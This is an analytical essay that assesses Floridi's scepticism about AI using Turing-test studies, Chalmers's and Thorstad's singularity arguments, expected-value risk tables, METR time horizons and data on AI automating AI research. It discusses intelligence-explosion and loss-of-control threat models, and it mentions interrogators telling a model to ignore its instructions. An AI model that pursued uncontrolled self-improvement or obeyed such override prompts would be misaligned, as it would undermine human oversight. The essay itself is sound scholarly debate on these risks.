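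One objection is that the researchers wrote the persona, after trying five prompts on seven models, so part of the success was theirs. Jones and Bergen reply that developers could train the same behaviour into the model. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) dealt with the problem by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish and predicted, before collecting any data, that the model would fail. Much less training text exists in Finnish than in English, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In the end, 17 of the 36 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

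Segersven and Henttonen measured the result as

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if they do no better than chance. The ratio was 0.03. With so few judges, however, the uncertainty is large, and the figures are also compatible with judges being right about two times in three. The software also told the model roughly how many words the human had written, which removed one possible clue. The American result is stronger, because interrogators there significantly preferred GPT-4.5 to the real person and did not merely fail to find a difference.

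Later tests partly support Floridi's complaint about lazy judges. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of conversations and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see what would happen, or told the witness to ignore its instructions. In Finland, judges who relied on colloquial language did worse than chance, while those who probed for the known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better. So some questions can probably still expose a machine, though most people don't ask them.

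Some of these questions concern experience, as Floridi and Chiriatti had suggested. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model handled climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In the American study, interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that any AI would know. This reverses the logic of the shoe question, because a machine can now be identified by how much it can answer.

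### Measuring offensive answers

The ethical test is harder to update because it measured little. Developers now train chatbots with human feedback, which penalises openly racist replies. A polite answer from a newer model to the 2020 question would therefore prove as little as the offensive answer did, since it might show only that the developers had dealt with that question.

A better test would change only the group a person appears to belong to. Researchers could ask a model to assess the same job application many times under names typical of different groups, and compare how often it recommended an interview. A consistent gap would reveal a bias even if every reply were courteous. The test would also avoid Blunt's objection, since it would measure the model's effect on people rather than the opinions of a character in a story. Floridi and Chiriatti's practical warning still holds despite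 the criticism. They were worried that cheap text would spread prejudice and falsehood, which it can do whether or not the machine understands what it writes.

### Could any result count against the claim?

The forecasts about performance have held up poorly, especially the one from 2022. The 2020 paper has held up better because it limited its claim about semantic questions to the time of writing, and allowed that these questions might one day stop exposing machines as people made the world friendlier to AI. It also treated passing the Turing test as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Floridi later compared this to a driving test, which a safe driver must be able to pass but an unsafe driver may pass too.

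Jones and Bergen largely agree that passing the Turing test does not establish intelligence. They say that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. But their results count against the claim that failing the test is a general sign of lacking intelligence. Whenever an interrogator judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, the real person failed the test. This happened to most of the people who were compared with GPT-4.5, and nobody would conclude that they lacked intelligence.

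The driving test also counts against Floridi because passing, though not proof that someone is a safe driver, makes it more likely, which is why the authorities license people who pass. The same must hold for any test that Floridi wants to use against machines. If unintelligent systems are more likely than intelligent ones to fail it, a pass must be at least slight evidence of intelligence. Suppose that someone puts the chance that a system is intelligent at 10%, and thinks that every intelligent system would pass but only a fifth of unintelligent ones would. A pass should then raise the estimate to about 36%. If four-fifths of unintelligent systems would pass, it should rise only to about 12%, but then there was no reason to expect an unintelligent system to fail.

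Floridi and Chiriatti attributed GPT-3's answer about the shoe to its lack of understanding, which implies that a system without understanding will tend to fail at such questions. When later systems succeed, Floridi and Chiriatti must either count the success as some evidence of understanding or admit that the earlier failure had little to do with understanding. They could consistently choose the second option and rest their case entirely on the argument that computers handle only the form of symbols, but then the tests would have illustrated their view without providing evidence for it.

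This is close to the fault that Floridi finds in singularitarianism, which he calls "irrefutable" because reason and evidence don't constrain it. A critic can always say that the latest success took no intelligence, just as a believer can always move the date of the singularity. The two cases aren't quite the same, though, because "Superintelligence will appear" is a prediction about events and needs evidence, while "Passing a test is not the same as understanding" is a claim about concepts. People can assess the second claim by argument, as they assess claims about what justice or knowledge is. So nobody should expect a benchmark score to refute it, or treat it as grounds for expecting machines to stop improving.

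Floridi admires Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, who promised in 1995 to eat his words if the internet did not collapse the following year. In 1997 Metcalfe put his article through a food processor in public and drank it. The aubergine bet was just as testable, with a date, a prize and a penalty. For a new bet, Floridi would have to name a task that he expects machines without understanding to fail, and say beforehand what he would conclude if they succeeded. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges and rewards as the next steps, so the task could be an hour's conversation with experts who earn money for each correct verdict.

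## Logical possibility and plausibility

Unlike the aubergine bet, Floridi's larger prediction has no deadline. In *Ultraintelligent Machines*, he says that true AI is possible only in the sense that a calculation lasting longer than the universe is possible, and that it will not happen. He is disappointed by experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time", because he thinks people should panic immediately if the Terminator is merely a long way off. His own answer is "not now, not never", to the best of present knowledge.

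This verdict combines three separate questions: whether superintelligence can exist at all, whether the methods engineers use today will lead to it, and whether the chance is too small to be worth acting on. Someone could consistently believe that superintelligence can exist, that language models will never achieve it, and that governments should prepare for it anyway. Floridi also switches between "true AI" and Good's "ultraintelligence", and an argument against one may not work against the other.

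### The Four Horsemen and the teapot

Hawking said that full AI "could" end the human race. Floridi goes further and grants that humanity would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but he gives this warning no more weight than the same warning about the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

Floridi is right that a conditional can be true even if its condition is never met. But his comparison with the Four Horsemen makes worry look silly only if superintelligence is about as unlikely as they are, which he has to show. Some conditionals are worth knowing. For example, "If the dam breaks, the town will flood" is a good reason to inspect the dam. Most of Bostrom's case was an attempt to show that a superintelligence would be dangerous, so if Floridi concedes that, he can dispute only how likely one is.

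Floridi argues that when believers say superintelligence "could" develop, they show only that the idea contains no contradiction. In the same sense, a relative you have never heard of could just have died and left you $10 million. An earthquake could happen in Japan in a much stronger sense. Floridi also borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe it does.

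The teapot argument depends on the premise that nothing in present or foreseeable computer science makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. Floridi states this premise and invites evidence against it, so the argument's strength depends on the evidence available at the time. In 2015 the premise was fairly easy to defend. Since then, several companies have built increasingly capable AI systems, including systems that have learned to solve research problems in mathematics and to win games they had never seen. This is the kind of evidence Floridi asked for, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming, and nobody has comparable evidence for the teapot.

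The Next Web's *Just because robots can’t enslave us today doesn’t mean A.I. will be safe forever* (2016), a hostile reply to Floridi's Financial Times column, objects that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen. This is true, but Floridi never denied it, and the same reasoning would equally support belief in Russell's teapot.

His comparison with the endless calculation requires a stronger assumption than the one with the teapot. A mathematician can work out how many steps such a calculation takes and show that no computer could finish it, but nobody has shown anything similar for superintelligence.

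### Flight and the solar system

A colleague in Floridi's department once argued that people should take the singularity very seriously because they had been wrong to think flying impossible. Floridi, shocked, replied that the argument is too permissive to be useful, because the same argument could be made for anything, such as becoming immortal.

His reply works if the colleague was relying only on past surprises, as he seems to have been in Floridi's account. Many things that people called impossible, such as perpetual motion, have also stayed impossible. But flight is a better example than Floridi allows. In 1850, birds already showed that no law of nature prevented heavier-than-air flight, though not that engineers would achieve it or when. Brains show the same about human-level intelligence, whereas no known immortal person shows that immortality is possible.

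Floridi has since answered that nature also made the solar system, and it doesn't follow that people can make one. He is right that an example in nature shows only that a thing can exist. But people can't build a solar system because it would take a star's worth of matter. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so the obstacle must be something else. Floridi suggests that it is ignorance, especially about how the brain works.

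Ignorance of the brain is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because people may be able to build intelligence without understanding it. Evolution produced brains without any understanding or plan, and machine learning is a little like evolution in this respect. Engineers write a training procedure but don't design the solutions it finds, and researchers who look inside the finished models can explain only part of what they do. Ignorance of the brain does still make it hard to predict what any method will produce.

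### Trees and zeros

Floridi also doubts that present methods lead anywhere near superintelligence. He can't see how it would develop from the skills a car needs to park in a tight spot. He writes that climbing to the top of a tree is the end of the journey, not the first step towards the moon. He credits this point to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI research.

Comparing AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon assumes that present methods have a limit well short of superintelligence. Parking software certainly had such a limit, since no amount of improvement would have enabled it to do mathematics. It is less clear that the methods behind GPT-6 Astra do. Astra did well at games that nearly every system had failed at six months earlier. This shows that any limit on its methods is higher than it seemed in 2022, but not that they can reach superintelligence, since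 a climber can also make steady progress up a very tall tree without getting near the moon.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers a similar worry, that designers who improve a system by small steps may reach a peak from which every further step leads down. He replies that intelligence varies along so many dimensions that there are an enormous number of paths upwards, and that designers can also leap to a promising area they see some distance away. This makes a dead end less likely for AI research as a whole. But it doesn't support the expectation that language models in particular will become superintelligent, because a leap may mean giving them up for another method.

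Floridi weakens the comparison when he predicts, in the same paragraph, "increasingly smart machines" that will do more and more tasks, including some beyond human abilities. If the moon stands for conscious understanding, such machines may bring nobody closer to it. But if it stands for outdoing people at everything, including designing machines, then each new task is progress toward it, and Floridi doesn't explain why progress should stop before machines can design other machines better than people do.

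He uses the comparison with adding zeros against people who think machine intelligence is low but growing, so true AI will arrive sooner or later. The comparison works only if present systems have no intelligence at all and the intelligence of a whole is the sum of the intelligence of its parts. The second assumption is false for brains, which are intelligent even though no single neuron is.

Whether present systems have zero intelligence depends on whether "intelligence" includes understanding. If it does, they may well have none, but that zero would not measure what machines can do, which Floridi expects to keep increasing. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions" for the purposes of his argument. He says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent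 or conscious.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers tries to show that superintelligence is more than a bare logical possibility. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
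2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". By defeaters he means disasters, a lack of motivation or active prevention that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

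Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He admits that someone could resist the second argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck. This is probably a better reply for Floridi than the one about the solar system. However unlikely brains were, anyone who asks how hard they are to produce already has one, so their existence is little evidence of the difficulty.

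The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but people cannot easily improve the method to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain has a similar limitation, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Computer programs and learning algorithms are different, because people usually find ways to improve them soon after building them. An opponent could object that human intelligence is at or near a limit, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached such a limit so recently.

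The step to AI++ is the most doubtful. It assumes that a system's ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to its intelligence. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 steps, the last machine is over 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thinks that small gains in ability tend to lead to large gains in what designers achieve. His evidence is that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person seems small compared with the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. This one case is suggestive, but hardly enough to show that 10% gains would continue for 49 steps.

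Floridi doubts that intelligence will survive as a unified concept, but Chalmers also states a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion without referring to intelligence. It requires only an ability that improves along with the ability to create systems that have more of it, and that people can give to machines to a greater degree than they have it themselves. His example is programming. If programming skill also correlates with something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, both could grow explosively. This version doesn't require the machines to understand what they are doing. Floridi's decoupling of agency from intelligence therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though it might make the name unsuitable.

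The philosopher David Thorstad stresses how ambitious the singularity hypothesis is, since under it machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. That is a fair complaint about the step to AI++, but it matters less for the earlier steps, and a machine only somewhat more capable than any human might already be hard to control. Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end long before there is a singularity. That possibility doesn't refute Chalmers's conclusion, because he counts disasters among his defeaters.

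In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. His argument gives reasons to think that superintelligence within centuries is far more likely than Russell's teapot, but no reason to think that any particular method will produce it.

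### Small chances and wooden stakes

Chalmers also says that if there is even a small chance of a singularity, people need to think hard about what form it will take. The usual way to support such a claim is to multiply the chance of a disaster by its size:

expected lives saved = chance of extinction × share of that chance removed × lives at stake

Suppose that a $10 billion research programme would remove a tenth of whatever chance there is that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the chance:

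| Chance of extinction without the programme | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.8 | $12.5 billion |

The programme looks like a bargain if the chance is one in a thousand, but it is a waste of money if the chance is one in a billion. Saying that the chance is small is therefore not enough to settle whether the programme is worth funding. Floridi's claim that superintelligence is "utterly implausible" doesn't settle it either, because he gives no probability.

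Some defenders of this reasoning also count the future people who would live if humanity survived. If there were a thousand trillion of them, the programme would save 100,000 expected lives even if the probability were one in a billion. Floridi objects that such reasoning seems able to justify almost anything. When people at conferences told him that it was better to be safe than sorry, he answered that by the same logic they should always carry a wooden stake in case they met a vampire.

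One reply is that fears without evidence tend to cancel out. It is just as easy to imagine a spirit that punishes people for carrying stakes, and there is no more reason to expect the vampire than the spirit. Evidence can make one fear more credible than another, and there is some evidence that machines are becoming more capable. But a precaution must also be likely to help, and Floridi's objection has some force here against work on AI risk, because research that makes systems easier to control may also make them easier to sell and so speed up their development. The size of the disaster is no reason to fund a programme if nobody can tell whether it would raise or lower the risk.

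Another reply is to ignore all chances below some threshold, such as one in a million. Any exact threshold is arbitrary, but it would let us ignore vampires. It would let us ignore superintelligence only if someone could show that the chance of superintelligence is below the threshold. The British computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, thought superintelligence highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagines, but he also doubted that people are good at estimating or dealing with huge events of very low probability. He pointed out that they do badly even with global warming, which is far more probable. His doubt is equally a reason to distrust the lower rows of the table and any certainty that the chance is negligible.

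The possibility of error also affects the estimate itself. Suppose that Floridi's arguments persuade someone to put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a billion. If this person allows a 1% chance that the arguments are mistaken, and would put the chance of extinction at 10% if they were, the overall estimate should be about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. The same allowance hardly changes the estimate for vampires, because even if the usual case against them were mistaken, nobody would have a reason to put the chance that they exist at 10%.

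### What forecasters expect

Floridi warns against relying on experts' predictions. In 2004, for example, Bill Gates wrongly predicted that spam would be solved in two years. Forecasts of advanced AI don't prove that it will arrive, but they do show whether informed people consider it plausible or merely logically possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts together with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their views from spring 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts,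 showed much earlier dates for its AGI questions in July 2026, though it used different definitions.

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their method. The table includes results from the 2023 survey, where the date is the year by which the researchers saw a 50% chance of the event.

| Who | Event | Middle estimate |
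|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 |

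The researchers' two answers are hard to reconcile. Machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The date for outperforming people at every task was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Forecasts that change so much with the wording of the question, and from one year to the next, deserve little trust as dates.

They also don't support the most alarming claims. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the institute's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, and that the experts disagreed widely with one another. But in another report on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially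 underestimating progress. The forecasting group AI Futures moved its own dates slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Its forecasts include when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Floridi would point out that many people in AI have a financial incentive to say it will succeed. This is a good reason to discount what company leaders say, but it hardly explains why superforecasters, most of whom don't work in AI, gave a slightly earlier date than the experts.

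The best-known dissenters mostly doubt present methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026. The same month, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of these models, disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Both could be right even if superintelligence is possible and not very distant. If LeCun is right, researchers still have to find another method, and nobody knows how long that will take.

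Floridi's warning about experts also applies to his own expert prediction, "not now, not never". Experts have erred in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021. Others thought flying impossible, and in 2022 Floridi himself saw no realistic prospect of a machine that would pass the Turing test. If experts are unreliable, it is sensible to avoid extreme probabilities, including the zero implied by "never". If experts who say something will never happen were wrong only one time in twenty, Floridi's statement would leave a 5% chance of superintelligence, and he agrees that humanity would be in deep trouble if it came.

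## Growth, saturation and the record since 2020

Many people who expect superintelligence soon base their dates on growth curves. Floridi writes that Singularitarians turn to mathematics "when all other arguments fail", and that their favourite example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He replies that Moore's Law is running out, because components can shrink only so far before they melt, and that a quantity that has grown exponentially for a while need not keep doing so.

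### Turkeys and sigmoid curves

Floridi illustrates the second reply with a joke from The Economist. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014. If the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, since turkeys have grown by about 1% a year, and after 6,000 more years at that rate a single bird would weigh roughly thirty times as much as the Earth. But the projection wrongly assumes that selective breeding can keep having the same effect.

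Growth of this kind often follows a sigmoid curve, which is close to exponential at first, then slows and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and at first double with every step.

| Step | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
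| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

At step 5 the columns differ by at most 3%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI. Someone who had only the first five steps couldn't tell whether the ceiling was a thousand or a million, or whether there was one at all. Believers therefore can't infer from rapid growth that it will last.

Critics can't infer much either, because they can know that growth will flatten without knowing where. If human ability stood at 100 on this scale, both sigmoids would pass it by step 7, and the lower one would level off at ten times the human level. To get from "growth will saturate" to "there will be no superintelligence", Floridi needs a reason to think that the ceiling is near or below human ability. A turkey's legs and heart can support only so much weight, which is a reason to expect a ceiling on its size, but he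 doesn't offer a comparable reason for machines.

People have wrongly predicted both endless growth and an early slowdown. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Theodore Modis fitted a sigmoid to the growth of complexity in the universe, and that it put the fastest growth at around 1990, before most people had heard of the internet.

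Floridi's point about Moore's Law is better supported, but it matters less than it seems to. Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of only 1.4 a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the supply of AI chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, and that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Most of the growth has therefore come from buying more chips and using them better. Both have limits too, such as electricity and capital, but not the ones Floridi describes.

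### The condition for an intelligence explosion

Even a trend that continued for decades wouldn't be an intelligence explosion. In Good's argument, machines speed up the research that produces better machines, so progress must accelerate without extra people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, work out when this would happen.

They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is high when training a model to a given level of ability takes little computation. If the number of researchers and computers stays fixed, efficiency affects its own further growth in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which can then do some of the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

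E = d + m > 1

Here E is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, d is the direct effect of past discoveries, and m is the contribution of more capable machine researchers.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months. If E is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes four years. If E is 1, every doubling takes twelve months. If E is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. No real machine can become infinitely efficient, so E would have to fall eventually, and the explosion would be the steep part of a sigmoid.

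In agriculture, semiconductors and other traditional industries, d is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Machine researchers have to make up the difference, so if d is 0.4, m must be above 0.6. Good's argument assumes that m is large enough.

It might be large enough only for a while. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI probably helps most where a computer can easily check the result.

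### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect explosive growth after that.

Thorstad challenges one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, falls in inverse proportion to a system's intelligence. Bostrom supports this assumption with Moore's Law, supposing that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. But Thorstad cites an estimate that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that only enormous increases in labour and money kept Moore's Law going.

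Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are deeper and more wary. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Machine researchers would face the same problem, he argues, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

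Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated but the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would be only ten times faster. Someone also has to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and it's hard to see how all of this could become thousands of times faster overnight.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on a circuit grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in performance.

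This argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Toby Walsh, himself a critic of the singularity, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and says that no plausible one exists so far. A year after his article appeared, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published such a measure, its time horizons.

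The comparison with fishing is also less decisive than it looks, because more people can land more fish even when each fish takes longer to catch. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research, where progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. In the formula, depleting the pond lowers d, and Thorstad would need to show that m can't make up for it. Still, he claims only that believers have not given a strong argument for explosive growth, and showing that such growth is consistent with diminishing returns doesn't provide one.

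Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author try to supply the argument in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also model the conditions for strong growth, assuming that doubling the amount of computation roughly doubles the number of machine researchers.

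A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to this assumption because a thousand identical copies would share the same blind spots. The co-author replied by imagining a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that duplicates her. Ava's copies could retrain and pursue different ideas, whereas a company that hired a thousand more people would have to accept less and less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies but not for a whole company of Avas, since science also advances through disagreement. Both are probably right about the numbers they have in mind, so the assumption gets weaker as the explosion adds copies. Phil Trammell makes a related point in an Epoch AI report of July 2026, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites: even after AI has automated research, limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay a singularity.

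Thorstad also argues that slower growth leaves a gap in the case for catastrophe. Bostrom's argument depends on a single project outpacing all others, which is much less likely if growth is gradual, because competitors and governments have time to react. Other arguments may be able to fill this gap.

### Time horizons and the Epoch index

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the model the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time.

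| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with a rise of about two hundredfold in three years.

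The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the start date chosen. In the January data, the horizon doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are about four months, although the institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over three years.

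These data show no flattening up to February 2026. But METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. If growth began to level off or suddenly sped up that spring, the measurements would hardly show it. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and a system that fails half the time at a day's work is far from able to replace the person who does it.

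Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose by about 16 points a year, so the pace has changed little since it increased in 2024.

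The index rises in a straight line while time horizons double, but the two don't conflict because they use different scales, as Walsh's point about logarithms suggests. An hour of human work at least has a meaning outside the test, whereas nobody can say how much intelligence 15 points on the index represent. Neither measure supports the view that AI had reached its plateau by the early 2020s, but Floridi never gave a date for the plateau, and both measures are compatible with a future one.

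### Machines doing AI research

The time horizon and the index measure what models can do, but the condition for an explosion depends on how much models speed up the research that produces their successors. Most of the evidence on this speed-up comes from AI companies. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. It also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings.

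AI can write much of the code without accounting for much of the progress. In a study of software developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed human intervention. In an independent trial by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

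Anthropic found in September 2026 that there had been no sustained twofold speed-up. This fits its 26% figure quite well. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues, more participation by AI in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

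In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, roughly three-fifths of that threshold.

They rightly describe the calculation as rough. Engineers may misjudge how much faster they work, and estimates of progress in algorithms range from about 3 to 10 times a year. There are no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising lately, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Even if that happens, it might be confined to programming and other work a computer can check, while abilities that matter more to the wider economy improve much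 more slowly.

This is the best support for Floridi's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. But it comes from measuring the feedback loop, which he never does, and it doesn't suggest that the loop must stay too weak to cause an explosion.

### The winter and the bubble

Floridi has made two forecasts about the business of AI. In February 2020, a few months before the release of GPT-3, he wrote in *AI and Its New Winter* (Floridi, 2020) that "a new AI winter is coming". He meant a period in which people give up exaggerated hopes, investors become more careful and journalists move on to other subjects. Such periods had occurred in the late 1970s and around 1990.

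The winter has not come. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. In Mind Matters (2024), a site that often publishes critics of AI, Jeffrey Funk claims that hype about AI had "almost died" in 2022, after a fall in the value of technology start-ups, and that generative AI revived it. If he is right, there was arguably a short winter, but it lasted only a few months, and the systems that ended it were the kind that Floridi and Chiriatti had compared with a typewriter.

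Floridi gave no date for the AI winter he forecast, so he could still claim to be right if one came in 2030. His practical advice doesn't depend on the forecast. He warned that a backlash could lead people to abandon useful tools along with their illusions about AI, and that the risks of AI would persist through any winter.

The second forecast is in a September 2024 paper, whose title DirectIndustry (2024) gives as *Why the AI Hype is another Tech Bubble*. According to PPC Land's *Yale study AI market shows classic tech bubble signs*, Floridi compares AI with five earlier bubbles, including the dot-com boom and cryptocurrency. These bubbles shared a disruptive technology, speculation beyond what the technology could do, new ways of valuing companies, many amateur investors and weak regulation. His main example is OpenAI, which investors valued at over $100 billion although it might lose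 $5 billion that year.

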